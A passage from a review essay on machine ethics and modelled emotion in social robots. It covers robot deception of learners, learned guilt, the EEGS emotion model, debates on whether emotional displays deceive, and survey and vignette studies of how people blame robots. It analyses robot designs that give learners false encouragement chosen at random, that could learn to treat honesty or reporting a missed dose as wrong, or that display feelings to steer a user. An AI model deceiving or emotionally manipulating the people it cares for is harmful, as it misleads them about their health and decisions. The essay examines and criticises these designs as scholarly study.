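That is roughly what the project did next. Chen and colleagues did not program the theories as rules. They used case-based reasoning, in which a program looks up a similar situation from the past and reuses the decision. Their design for the Nao robot works in four steps:

1. Somebody chooses a source of moral guidance in advance. This can be the opinions of ordinary adults, which the researchers call folk morality, or one of five theories: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care or virtue ethics.
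2. The robot describes the situation by two features. The learner's performance is acceptable or poor, and her emotional state is calm or frustrated.
3. It finds the closest case in the chosen set, for example by the distance between the two descriptions. Each case contains probabilities for telling the truth and for false encouragement, which come from surveys.
4. It picks one of these at random according to the probabilities, like spinning a roulette wheel with unequal slots. It then picks a gesture in the same way.

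Two features with two values each allow only four situations. If the case base covers all four, there is always an exact match, so the distance doesn't affect which case the robot uses. It would start to matter if the features became scales. Suppose the robot codes calm as 0 and frustrated as 1, and estimates 0.63 from a frown. If performance is the same in both cases, the frustrated case is 0.37 away and the calm one 0.63, so the robot would use the frustrated case and discard the uncertainty in its estimate.

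Emotion plays a much smaller part here than in the 2019 plan. The woman's frustration can change which case the robot uses, but not which theory, because someone has already chosen the theory. The robot has no modelled guilt or empathy. Chen and colleagues describe moral emotions as a future extension, and they were still implementing the architecture when they wrote.

In the paper's example, the learner has just made a mistake but is calm and performing acceptably. The robot consults the utilitarian cases and the wheel lands on deception, so the robot makes a happy gesture. This is an odd time to lie, since a calm learner seems able to take a correction.

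### What people said about misleading a learner

The cases came from two surveys in early 2020. In one, 100 adults recruited online said what they thought was right, and in the other, 22 ethics experts said what each of the five theories would recommend. Both groups considered an older adult learning to sort pills and a child playing a board game. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022) lists folk morality and every theory except social justice as cautious about deception in the risky pill task when the learners were performing poorly.

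If so many theories agree, a robot has little need of emotion to choose between them in the case that matters most. *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality* suggests that a robot might instead choose a theory based on specific features of the interaction. Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *From HHI to HRI*, mention one such feature, whether the task concerns health care or a game. They add that the project's surveys had so far concerned people dealing with other people, and that whether the answers carry over to robots is largely an open question.

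Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues took up that question in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, using three new online surveys from early 2023. In one, 86 people read about a human who might deceive a learner. In another, 82 read about a robot in the same position, and in the third, 78 also watched videos of a robot in most of the scenes. The learner is an older adult sorting pills, a child learning to swim, or a child or older adult playing Connect 4. The swimming teacher falsely promises to catch the child, while the learner's opponent in Connect 4 makes bad moves on purpose or lets the learner cheat.

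Most people opposed deception in the risky tasks. For pill sorting, deception was acceptable in 24% of answers when a human did it, 14% when a robot did it, and 23% when a robot did it and people had seen the video. For the game with an older adult, the figures were 62%, 60% and 52%, respectively. Melo Cruz and colleagues conclude that people judge a robot's deception much as they judge a human's. That seems too strong for the game with a child, where acceptance was 71% for a human and 51% for a robot, although different people took each survey.

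In the published counts, answers also varied with the learner's state. The table gives the share of people in the text-only robot survey who accepted deception.

| Learner | Calm, doing well | Frustrated, doing well | Frustrated, doing badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adult sorting pills | 16% | 23% | 12% |
| Child learning to swim | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Older adult playing Connect 4 | 51% | 63% | 66% |
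| Child playing Connect 4 | 46% | 48% | 59% |

Frustration made people somewhat more willing to let the robot mislead an older adult about her pills, but much less willing to let it trick a child into deep water. With the videos, the rise for pills was from 24% to 41%, but with a human instructor it was only from 27% to 28%. Melo Cruz and colleagues did not test these differences between calm and frustrated learners, and some may be due to chance. But if the pattern is real, a robot cannot learn from one task what frustration should mean in another.

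People accepted false praise least when the woman was doing badly and close to giving up, which is when a robot has most reason to offer it. In the games, by contrast, they accepted deception more readily when the player was doing badly, perhaps because losing a game hurts nobody.

When people explained their answers about pill sorting, they mostly talked about danger. In the text-only robot survey, the risk of serious harm or death came up in 61% of the explanations for rejecting all deception, and the view that a robot must always tell the truth came up in 38%. Nobody in either robot survey mentioned whether the older adult was calm or frustrated. People may not notice everything that influences them, but their explanations give little support to a design in which her frustration is one of only two factors in the robot's decision.

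The roulette wheel can also make the robot act against the majority's view. If deception had a probability of 14% in a given case, matching the overall share of answers that accepted it from a robot, the robot would lie about one time in seven. Over ten separate decisions, it would have about a 78% chance of lying at least once, although 86% of the answers opposed lying. Chen and colleagues introduced the randomness to keep the robot from being repetitive. That makes sense for gestures, but a robot meant to respect the majority should always tell the truth about the tablets.

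Melo Cruz and colleagues think their data could guide or help evaluate an ethical robot, but they did not run the architecture. Chen and colleagues had planned studies in which people would judge the choices of physical robots. The follow-up work used surveys about imagined scenes, so it cannot show whether the robot behaves acceptably with a real learner.

### Learning what to feel guilty about

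In both designs, people decide beforehand what counts as wrong, by choosing weights or collecting cases. A robot could instead learn its moral emotions from how others react. It would first learn what its actions lead to, and then how those results affect other people's goals. If an action regularly upset people, the robot would learn to assign a negative value to repeating it, which could serve as modelled guilt. Approval could produce something like pride in the same way.

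The adaptor has a limited form of this, since criticism from an operator raises its guilt. But the criticism does not change the weights, so the robot does not learn to regard a new kind of act as wrong. Arkin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could one day set some of the adaptor's parameters.

Learning from reactions would help with norms that nobody thought to write down. The trouble is that reactions are often a poor guide to harm. Suppose the robot gives each kind of remark a value V, starting at zero, and after every reaction r moves it halfway towards r:

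V ← V + 0.5 × (r − V)

The woman smiles at false praise (r = 1) and sighs at a correction (r = −1). After three of each, false praise has a value of 0.88 and correction has a value of −0.88, so the robot has learned to associate guilt with honesty.

The carer might find the wrong box a few days later and scold the robot. If the robot connects the scolding with its praise, the value of praise drops to −0.06. To make that connection, it needs a model of how the praise led to the wrong box. It also has to know whose reactions to learn from. A family that got angry whenever the robot reported a missed dose could teach it to feel guilty about reporting.

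A designer could limit the damage by keeping a few norms fixed, such as not lying about medicine, and letting the robot learn the rest. It might learn from this woman's reactions when to suggest a break or how bluntly to speak, because her displeasure is good evidence of a mistake in those cases.

### Is guilt only a penalty?

If the adaptor's guilt value were renamed "damage score", the helicopter would still lose the use of its bombs at the same moment. The word "guilt" therefore seems to describe an ordinary penalty and to make the machine sound more conscientious than it is. Arkin and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they write that the robot does not experience guilt as a human might, and that the word refers only to a variable that can change the robot's behaviour.

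Reisenzein and colleagues argue that a modelled emotion needs to play only some of the causal roles of the human one, and the adaptor's variable plays a few. It rises when the robot's own action does unexpected harm or when somebody criticises the robot, and it changes what the robot does later. It also works somewhat differently from a penalty. A program that maximises a score will still attack a target worth 80 if the penalty is 57.75, whereas the helicopter in the simulation could not use its bombs again however valuable the next target was. The sceptic's point applies better to Moral Coppélia, where expected guilt is one term in a sum.

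But a cut-off is not guilt either. Some countries similarly ban drivers who accumulate enough penalty points, and the ban doesn't depend on anyone feeling guilty. Arkin and colleagues also wrote that a robot which strictly obeys the laws of war already shows compassion, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. By that reasoning, obeying a rule could presumably stand in for guilt too.

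The adaptor lacks the drive towards restitution that Smits and De Boeck include among the features of guilt. Its four components measure only damage. The helicopter only withdraws, which in Haidt's scheme is closer to shame.

Arkin and colleagues mention another model, by the psychologist David Amodio and colleagues, that comes closer. In it, guilt first makes people less inclined to deal with someone they have wronged, then more inclined again when a chance to repair the wrong appears. A robot with this kind of guilt would stop praising the woman once it realised it had misled her, then look for a chance to go through the box with her again. Its guilt would fall when the morning tablet was back in the morning compartment.

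An engineer could get the same behaviour by combining a penalty for misleading her and a reward for correcting the mistake. The two programs might differ only in their variable names. The psychology of guilt would still have been of some use, because it gave the engineer a reason to include the reward.

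## Which emotions a robot should show

Norms apply to the emotions a robot shows as well as to what it does. Suppose the woman with the pill box shouts at the robot for pointing out her mistake. An appraisal model might produce both anger at the shouting and distress that the practice is going badly. A good carer might also feel some anger but would hide it, and the robot needs a way to make the same choice.

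### How EEGS chooses an emotion

EEGS, the Ethical Emotion Generation System, consults stored norms to make this choice. Suman Ojha developed it with Mary-Anne Williams, Benjamin Johnston and others. Ojha (2020), in *An Ethically-Guided Domain-Independent Model of Computational Emotions*, describes four stages:

1. The robot gives what somebody has just done a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). In the tests, these scores came from people who had rated the actions.
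2. It appraises the action, mostly with variables from OCC theory, such as how desirable, praiseworthy and unexpected the action was.
3. It converts the results into intensities for ten emotions, including joy, distress, gratitude, reproach and anger. The robot's simulated mood and personality affect the weights.
4. It uses its standards to settle on one emotion.

The formula for anger adds a term for the bad outcome to a term for blame, and surprise strengthens the blame:

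anger = undesirability + blame^(1 − unexpectedness)

Each term already includes its weight. Suppose a man called John shouts at the robot, and the terms are 0.2 for undesirability, 0.25 for blame and 0.5 for unexpectedness. Anger is then 0.2 + 0.25^0.5 = 0.7. If the robot had fully expected the shouting, anger would be only 0.45.

EEGS stores standards about who may show which emotion to whom. Ojha gives three examples for anger towards John.

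| Who might show anger to John | Is it acceptable? | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | No | 0.8 |
| Paul | Yes | 0.25 |
| David | No | 0.5 |

The robot averages these, counting each "no" as negative. The result is the coefficient of standard, CoS:

CoS(anger) = (−0.8 + 0.25 − 0.5) / 3 = −0.35

It then multiplies this by the strength of the emotion. Strength is the intensity i times a fixed number d for how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, ignoring the sign. For joy d is 1, for distress −0.81 and for anger −0.96. The product is the coefficient of ethics, CoE, and the robot adopts the emotion with the highest one:

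CoE = CoS × |d × i|

Suppose John's shouting also causes distress of 0.5, and the standards mildly favour showing distress, with a CoS of 0.2.

- Anger: −0.35 × 0.96 × 0.7 = −0.24
- Distress: 0.2 × 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.08

The robot shows distress, although its anger is stronger.

Ojha included the strength of the emotion for cases where anger is right despite the standards, such as when a kind and respected man tries to stab your best friend. But when the standards oppose anger, the formula makes the robot less likely to show it as it gets stronger. If the robot's anger rose from 0.7 to 1, its score would fall from −0.24 to −0.34. Adding the emotion's strength to the standards' value, instead of multiplying them, would allow strong anger to outweigh a standard against it. The standards can change if John keeps misbehaving, but the robot would need to respond to a stabbing immediately.

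Because the robot's standards change, a woman with dementia who shouted every day could gradually teach it that anger towards her was acceptable, even though her illness was to blame. Ojha also suggests that averaging in other people's standards makes the robot consider consequences as well as duties. This is doubtful, because whether Paul may be angry with John has little to do with how the robot's anger would affect John. If the robot came to accept that a daughter was often short with her mother, it would become more willing to be short with the mother too.

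### Rose and Lily

To test EEGS, Ojha asked four people who knew nothing about the research to write scenes between two characters. In one scene, the robot takes the part of Lily, a nurse caring for Rose, who has dementia. Rose loses her lucidity, shouts at Lily, tries to slap her and blocks the door. Later she becomes lucid again and apologises.

Ojha simulated the scene three times, with a user playing Rose. In one run, the robot adopted its strongest emotion. In another, it blended the intensities with a formula that would turn anger of 0.7 and distress of 0.5 into a single value of 0.73. In the last run, it used its standards. The table gives the robot's emotion as d × i, so negative numbers represent unpleasant emotions.

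| What Rose does | Strongest emotion | Blend | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greets Lily | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Orders her to do her hair | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Shouts at her | 0.39 | 0.42 | −0.19 |
| Tries to slap her | −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| Stops her leaving | −0.80 | −0.81 | −0.23 |
| Tells her to clean properly | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.06 |
| Asks how she feels | −0.74 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
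| Apologises | −0.60 | −0.58 | 0.31 |

With its standards, the robot stayed fairly calm after the attempted slap and forgave Rose as soon as she apologised. Without them, it was still upset after her apology. Ojha considers the stronger reactions believable but wrong for a nurse caring for a dementia patient, and that judgement seems right.

Some of the scores are odd. The robot is more pleased when Rose orders it about than when she greets it, and without its standards it is still quite pleased when she shouts. More seriously, in a second scene a boy called Andrew insults, slaps and kicks a companion robot, yet all but one of the fifteen published scores match the first fifteen for Rose. Rose's friendly greeting and Andrew's insult to the robot's favourite wrestler have identical scores, which casts doubt on at least one set of results.

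Ojha judged social acceptability by whether the robot's emotions became less negative, so a method that suppresses anger will score well almost by definition. Ojha admits that less negative emotion is not always more ethical, because it can come from a bias towards loved ones, but thinks the reduction is desirable in a case like Rose's. A robot that reacted mildly to cruelty because the culprit was its owner's son would show this kind of bias.

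The other test was an online survey with 153 responses. Some participants rated the actions in six scenes, and others estimated how strongly the person each action was directed at would feel each of eight emotions. Ojha ranked the emotions for each of 48 actions and checked how far down the ranking the model's choice was. The median choice was one place from the top with the standards and two places without them. The difference is small because, on average, about three emotions were rated nearly the same as the top one.

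The survey also asked what a person would feel, not what a robot should show, so the result means at most that the standards made EEGS's emotions more human. Ojha acknowledges that all the evaluations took place in simulation and none involved people interacting with a robot.

### When calm is the wrong response

Malle and Scheutz's robot that coldly blamed a man for hitting a child broke a norm by showing too little emotion, even if its judgement was right. Ojha's measure of acceptability would favour this robot because its response is hardly negative. EEGS could do better with a standard that made anger towards the man acceptable. However, its standards specify only the emotion, who shows it and to whom, so the same standard would apply whether he had hit a child or spilled a drink. The robot would also have to consider who was listening, since the child may need comfort and a social worker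 may want a plain account.

A robot can also seem cold when nobody has done anything wrong. In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, Scheutz imagines a robot helping an older woman out of bed. If she shows pain, she will probably expect some empathy. The robot can lift her without showing any, but she may then think it does not care. In Scheutz's experiments with robots that could refuse commands, people accepted the refusals partly because the robots gave reasons and partly because their voices expressed emotion.

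A robot could do all of this without emotion in its judgement, by looking up a suitable expression in a table. Scheutz doubts that such surface rules would work well for long, because they cannot cover every situation and would sometimes produce expressions that people did not know how to interpret. A modelled emotion might do better, since one variable could keep the robot's voice, face and later behaviour consistent. Consistency matters because a robot that sounded shocked by the blow and then cheerfully offered the man tea would be stranger than one that stayed cold throughout.

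### Is a robot's emotion a deception?

If a robot sounds outraged but feels nothing, it may seem to be lying. In 2006, Robert and Linda Sparrow made this objection to robots in elderly care. They argued that people usually feel loved by a robot because they are mistaken about what it is. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, Coeckelbergh replies by separating three claims within the objection.

- **The robot intends to deceive.** Coeckelbergh answers that existing robots have no intentions, and that their designers usually want communication to go smoothly. Deception is also sometimes harmless. Nobody objects to children's films in which bears talk and have feelings.
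- **Its emotions are not real.** This may mean that they come from a machine instead of a living body, but people happily respond to artificial characters in films and games. It may also mean that they express no inner self. Coeckelbergh points out that some Eastern traditions do without such a self, and that the demand for emotional authenticity is a fairly recent, Romantic idea.
- **It pretends to be something it is not.** This assumes a sharp line between what the robot is and how it appears. Coeckelbergh draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, to question that line. The robot may appear as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and it is not obvious that only the first appearance is true.

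Coeckelbergh suggests that people should ask whether a robot's emotion is appropriate rather than authentic. An authentic emotion is supposed to come from a living being or express its true self. An appropriate one suits the social situation, and people and robots would have to learn what suits each setting. A service robot might need only a friendly manner, while a companion robot's emotions would have to seem deeper. He offers this as speculation about the future. For now, he advises designers who want people's trust to avoid making robots that seem deceptive, because most people still expect an emotion to express something inside.

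Coeckelbergh's replies do not fully answer the objection. A forged banknote has no intentions either, but it can still mislead a shopkeeper, and the forger is responsible. Children can learn that the bear in the film is a drawing, but someone with dementia may be unable to keep in mind that her companion is a machine. Coeckelbergh does agree with the Sparrows that using a robot to reduce human contact is a moral problem, though he thinks it should not be called deception.

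A robot's emotional display can be appropriate and still harm people, because they use emotional expressions to decide what to do, and the display may lead them to the wrong decision. For example, a swindler at a funeral may express sympathy in exactly the right words and tone, but the widow would be wrong to rely on it when he offers to look after her money.

Díaz and Blatter, in *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, start from the practical role of emotional expressions. Someone who cries is appealing for help, and someone who shouts is warning others to back off. Díaz and Blatter argue that whether we should respond to an expression does not depend on whether the emotion is genuine. A child who throws a tantrum because she wants sweets for dinner is really angry, but her parents should probably not give in. If a robot's program makes it frown before it attacks, people should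 keep away when it frowns, whether or not it is angry.

On this view, the other features of emotion that accompany the expression are what matter. Díaz and Blatter list five typical features: feelings, bodily changes, a tendency to act in a certain way, an evaluation of the situation, and the goals or desires behind it. A robot may have only some of these.

This helps to distinguish honest displays from misleading ones. If the pill-sorting robot looks worried only when it has found a mistake, the woman has good reason to check her box, even though the robot feels nothing. If it looks worried at random to seem lifelike, it misleads her about her tablets. If it looks hurt when she wants to stop, she may carry on to spare feelings it does not have. The Sparrows feared this kind of deception. Experiments with robots that display distress can test how strongly people respond to such appeals.

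### The affect dilemma

Scheutz thinks there are moral reasons both for and against giving robots emotion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People expect robots that talk and act on their own to notice human emotions and to show emotions themselves.
2. They interpret a lack of emotion as indifference.
3. So complex robots without affect will hurt people, which is a moral reason not to build them.
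4. A robot with affect either displays emotions it does not have or has genuine ones.
5. If it only displays them and gets them wrong, it will hurt people. If it gets them right, people may become attached to a machine that cannot return their affection, and the machine could exploit this.
6. If its emotions are genuine but do not match human ones, misunderstandings could hurt both sides. If they do match, it will have negative emotions as people do, and so could suffer.
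7. So there are also moral reasons not to build robots with affect.

Scheutz thinks people cannot give up their emotions and probably wouldn't want to, and he doesn't expect researchers to stop building intelligent machines. He therefore concludes that giving robots genuine affect is the lesser evil. It could help a robot decide quickly with limited computing power, and discomfort at its own bad conduct could restrain it. Affect would also make two-way relationships between people and robots possible. Scheutz accepts that this choice may cause suffering in machines in order to reduce it in people.

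It is hard to justify giving real feelings to a robot that helps a woman fill her pill box. A robot's blank manner might disappoint her, but somebody could reduce the disappointment by explaining what the robot can and cannot do. A capacity for suffering would be a far more serious problem, and a manufacturer could copy it into thousands of machines. Once the woman had learned to fill her box, her family would also have to ask whether they could switch the robot off, a question Scheutz raises about machines with feelings. Real feelings would not guarantee a two-way relationship either, because a robot capable of affection might not feel any for her.

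### Whether modelled emotion avoids the dilemma

The fourth premise leaves out a robot with a modelled emotion, such as a guilt variable that affects its choices without giving us any reason to think it feels guilty. It is unclear which side of Scheutz's division this robot belongs on. He describes affect broadly, as a process that controls behaviour in matters important to the agent's well-being, and one that does not require feeling. One of his examples is a computer operating system that becomes "stressed" by too many user demands and responds by refusing new connections. Such a system could have affect of its own in his sense, but few people would worry about its suffering. Scheutz ties the danger to complex agents that are aware of their own states, so the sixth premise does not cover every robot whose emotions affect its behaviour.

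To avoid giving the wrong impression, a robot mainly needs two of the features of emotion that Díaz and Blatter list, an evaluation of the situation and a tendency to act on it. To suffer, it would presumably need unpleasant feelings. Díaz and Blatter take no position on which features make something an emotion, but they think AI systems could easily have evaluations and are much less likely to have feelings of bodily change. An engineer can therefore aim to give a robot evaluations and tendencies to act without the feelings that could make it suffer.

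This solution may work only for fairly simple robots. Scheutz takes seriously the philosopher Aaron Sloman's idea that emotions such as guilt and infatuation can emerge from the interaction of other mental processes, without anyone designing them. Computers already get into unplanned states in this way, for example when two programs each wait for the other and neither can continue. If Sloman is right, an engineer who tried to build a very human-like mind with only modelled emotions might accidentally produce real ones. A pill-sorting robot with a few emotion variables is far from being such a mind, which is one reason to keep its design simple.

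Modelled emotion does not solve the problem of one-sided attachment. A guilt variable makes the robot's apologies more reliable and so may make the woman fonder of it, but the robot still cannot care for her in return. The designer can limit the attachment by choosing which emotions the robot shows. Concern about a misplaced tablet would be acceptable because it gives her accurate information about the box. Regret after bad advice would also be acceptable if the robot then corrected the advice. But the robot should not look lonely when she leaves or say that it missed her. A lonely user might well prefer a robot that did, and would lose some comfort without this behaviour.

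## How people judge such robots, and how the models are tested

A robot's protest can change what a person does, even if nothing in the robot corresponds to distress. Briggs and Scheutz had people order a small humanoid robot to knock down several towers, including one it had just built. When the robot objected and acted upset, more participants gave up on the order, and participants felt less comfortable giving it.

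Two follow-up studies looked at what made the protest work. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, compared a small humanoid robot with one that did not look human. In their initial results, the robot's shape made no significant difference to what people did or to how much agency they thought it had. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object*, found that the protest had to be in words to work, but that the robot didn't have to say them aloud.

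These experiments used live robots, but they tested displays of emotion rather than a model of emotion. They show that people respond to a robot's appeal whether or not it is justified. A pill-sorting robot that could persuade a carer not to skip a check might also persuade a tired woman not to go home. A better test would include both justified and unjustified protests, and count the robot as successful if people gave way only to the justified ones.

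In *Good Robots, Bad Robots*, Jaime Banks compared moral judgements made online with those made in person. People in an online survey, and a smaller group in a laboratory, saw a human or a robot respond to moral dilemmas in good or bad ways. They judged the behaviour much the same whether it came from a human or a robot. But the type of agent and its physical presence affected how much responsibility they assigned. Online surveys may therefore be a fair guide to which acts people think are wrong, but a less reliable guide to whom they would blame.

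### Dilemmas in a mine

Most experiments on robots' moral decisions are vignette studies, in which people judge a decision described in a story. In the best known, *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues ran two online experiments with 316 people in total. In the story, a runaway train is about to kill several miners. A repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner instead. The researchers reported that people expected the robot, more than the man, to sacrifice one for many, and blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so.

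Only part of this result has held up. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reanalysed 127 answers from the first experiment. 73.5% of people considered it permissible for the robot to divert the train and 65.4% considered it permissible for the man, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In later American replications, people applied the same norms to both. The difference in blame held up better but was small, averaging about a quarter of a standard deviation across studies with more than 3,000 Americans.

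Komatsu and colleagues then ran two experiments. The first used the original story with 503 people in Japan. In the second, the agent could save four miners only by opening a chute, which would drop another miner to his death. That experiment included 712 people in Japan and 422 in the United States. The table gives the average blame on a sliding scale.

| Story | Robot intervenes | Human intervenes | Robot does nothing | Human does nothing |
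|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch (Japan) | 36.3 | 38.3 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Chute (Japan and US) | 42.4 | 41.2 | 23.7 | 14.3 |

In both stories, people blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, by 0.30 and 0.36 standard deviations. A gap of 0.36 means that a randomly chosen person who judged the robot would give more blame than a randomly chosen person who judged the human about 60% of the time. In the second experiment, the gap was 0.42 among Japanese participants and 0.24 among Americans, and the American gap was not statistically significant on its own.

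People blamed the robot much more for opening the chute and killing one person than for leaving it shut and letting four die. They were less forgiving of a robot's inaction than of a man's, but this doesn't show that they want robots to be utilitarians.

The averages also exclude people who refused to judge the robot, for example because they thought it was just a machine or that its designers were to blame. In the second experiment, these people made up 25.1% of the Americans and 18.7% of the Japanese who read about a robot. The results therefore describe people who are willing to treat a robot as something one can blame.

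*Innocence over utilitarianism* gives another reason to doubt that people want robots to consider only the number of lives saved. In its eight experiments, with 3,752 people, a robot had to choose whom to rescue and could not do nothing. People thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved two people who had caused the accident. The same pattern appeared in a web survey of about 19,000 people. To act as people prefer, a robot would need to know who was at fault, which often depends on what those involved knew and intended.

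Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people blame the man less than the robot for inaction because they can more easily imagine his reasons. If so, a robot might reduce the difference by giving its own reasons. Malle and Phillips report that a robot's justifications reduce people's moral criticism and preserve their trust, but that explanations alone do not. The pill-sorting robot could explain a delay by saying it had estimated a high chance of frustration. To justify the delay, it would have to say why a short break was worth leaving the tablet in the wrong place for ten minutes.

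### A robot that gives moral advice

Social robots are more likely to give advice than to divert a train. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) changed the mine story so that a repairman asked a robot or human assistant what to do. They recruited 555 people and kept 71 to 77 in each of four groups. Of those who read about the robot, 38.9% rejected it as a target of blame.

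People blamed the robot adviser more than the human one, especially when it advised doing nothing. For that advice, they rated the robot's blame at 5.26 and the human's at 3.39 on a scale from 0 to 10. They trusted and liked both advisers more when they recommended saving the four miners.

Starr and colleagues also distinguished moral trust, meaning trust in an adviser's ethics and sincerity, from capacity trust, meaning trust in its reliability and skill. On a scale from 0 to 7, moral trust averaged 4.55 for the human and 3.66 for the robot. Capacity trust did not differ overall, but when both recommended action, the robot scored higher than the human (5.15 to 4.66). A single question about trust would have hidden the difference between the two kinds. A woman may likewise trust a robot to know where a tablet goes but not trust its reasons for telling her.

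### Do people want machines to decide at all?

In the mine studies, people judged a decision that the robot had made. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, asked whether a machine should make such decisions at all. They ran nine studies in 2018 or earlier, before most people had talked to a language model. Participants typically rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for a machine or a human to decide.

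| Decision | Human | Machine | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and death while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Risky surgery, and the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Risky surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

The differences for driving, parole and the drone strike are several times the gap in blame in the mine studies, and those for surgery are about twice that gap. People who objected to the machine also tended to see it as less able to think and feel. But in the study where the surgery succeeded, only the machine's perceived ability to think statistically explained part of the aversion.

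To test whether lack of feeling is the main problem, Bigman and Gray had 240 people listen to a recording of a medical computer. In one version, the computer spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions. In the other, it spoke expressively and said it could experience them. People rated the expressive version higher on capacity for feeling (1.95 versus 1.14), but not significantly higher on permissibility (2.43 versus 2.29).

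This is a weak test of the idea. Even the expressive computer scored below 2 out of 5 for feeling, so most people evidently did not believe it had emotions. With 120 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 0.36 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings may have seemed eerie, which could have cancelled out any benefit. The computer also only claimed to have emotions, and participants did not hear it make a better decision because of them.

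Other changes had a larger effect. When 100 people could choose who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone. For serious decisions, the pill-sorting robot could similarly recommend an action to the carer and leave the choice to her.

### What makes a robot seem to feel

A robot's job can affect how much emotion people attribute to it. Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, gave 151 people in London written descriptions of robots. The robots had the same abilities but either commercial jobs, such as sales, or social ones, such as keeping lonely people company. On a scale from 0 to 100, the robots with social jobs scored 25.9 for emotion and those with commercial jobs scored 13.5. The two groups scored almost the same for thinking.

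This complicates any test of modelled emotion. If researchers introduced one pill-sorting robot as a "companion" and another as a "device", people might see more emotion in the first before either had done anything. In another of Wang and Krumhuber's studies, people were more willing to protect robots from harm when the robots had high social value, and this willingness was associated with how much emotion they attributed to the robots.

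Age affects these attributions too. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (2025) reports three studies with a combined 415 participants and one with 156 adults. Children generally thought that a humanoid robot had a mental life and moral standing. Older children were less likely to think that it could feel, and adults overwhelmingly rejected the idea. A young child might therefore feel guilty about a display of sadness that an adult recognises as a performance, so a study with adults does not show that the display is safe in a classroom.

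Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments by a researcher named Joo in which people assigned considerably more blame to an AI if they thought its mind was more like a human's. The experiments concerned real incidents, such as software that labelled photographs in a racist way. In some of them, Joo gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. A manufacturer might welcome people blaming the AI if it drew attention away from the company.

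*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), by contrast, reports that perceived agency brought judgements of machines closer to judgements of humans, while perceived feeling had no such effect. It also describes more than 80 earlier experiments, from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If people treat a robot more like a person when it seems to think and plan, giving it better reasoning about other minds might change their judgements more than giving it a sadder voice.

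A robot's appearance has mixed effects. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* reports a study in which people read about a dilemma and saw pictures of the agent that resolved it. They judged the same decision less ethical when it came from a humanoid robot than from a human or a traditional-looking robot. Briggs and colleagues found no significant effect of humanoid appearance on whether people gave way to a robot's protest. Both findings can be true, because the first concerned opinions about a decision and the second concerned how people acted with a robot in front of them.

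### Scripts, hidden operators and working models

An experiment can test how people react to a robot without testing the robot's software. Researchers often have a hidden human operator listen to the participant and choose what the robot says, while the participant believes the robot is acting on its own. This method, called "Wizard of Oz", is a good way to find out whether people would like a tactful robot before anyone has built one. It cannot show that a program would recognize when tact was necessary, because the operator makes that judgment.

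| Study | What participants did | Where the robot's conduct came from |
|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, Komatsu and colleagues | Read a story and judged the agent | The researchers wrote it |
| Starr and colleagues | Read a story with drawings | The researchers wrote it |
| Bigman and Gray, on emotional voice | Listened to a recording | The researchers scripted it |
| Briggs and colleagues | Gave orders to a physical robot | The researchers chose the form of the protest |
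| Wächter and Lindner | Answered a humanoid robot's questions about other robots | The researchers based the other robots' choices on ethical theories |
| Pipitone and colleagues | Watched a robot, mostly live | An appraisal model |

In the fifth study, *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner had a real humanoid robot ask 30 people how much they blamed other robots, which existed only in stories, for their decisions in moral dilemmas. Those decisions followed utilitarianism, duty-based ethics or a theory based on values.

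Pipitone and colleagues came closest to testing a working model with an audience, but they had no version of the robot without the model. The tests of Moral Coppélia used questionnaires, those of EEGS used simulations and a survey, and the pill-sorting surveys asked about imagined scenes. None of these studies shows what a modelled emotion or a theory of mind adds when a robot is helping somebody. Researchers need to run the same robot with and without the component to find out.

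### Scheutz's method

Scheutz, in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, sets out a way to make this comparison:

1. Define the affective state by what it does in the program. "Fear", for example, might be a value that rises when the agent meets danger and makes it more likely to keep away.
2. Build one agent with this state and another without it, for the same task.
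3. Choose a measure of performance, such as the number of agents that survive.
4. Run both in many environments and with many settings, so that the result does not depend on one lucky choice.
5. Divide performance by cost, which includes the cost of maintaining the component and running its calculations.

The last step matters because emotion may offer a quick, good enough answer rather than the best one. In chess, a program that searches many moves ahead will probably beat one that relies on simulated frustration. Scheutz would compare how many games each wins relative to the computing it uses.

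He illustrates a possible benefit with a robot that keeps asking for directions in a noisy room. The robot has one variable for positive affect, P, and another for negative affect, N. Both start at zero, and each failure moves N part of the way towards 1. They change the expected value of trying again:

value = (1 + P² − N²) × probability of success × benefit − cost

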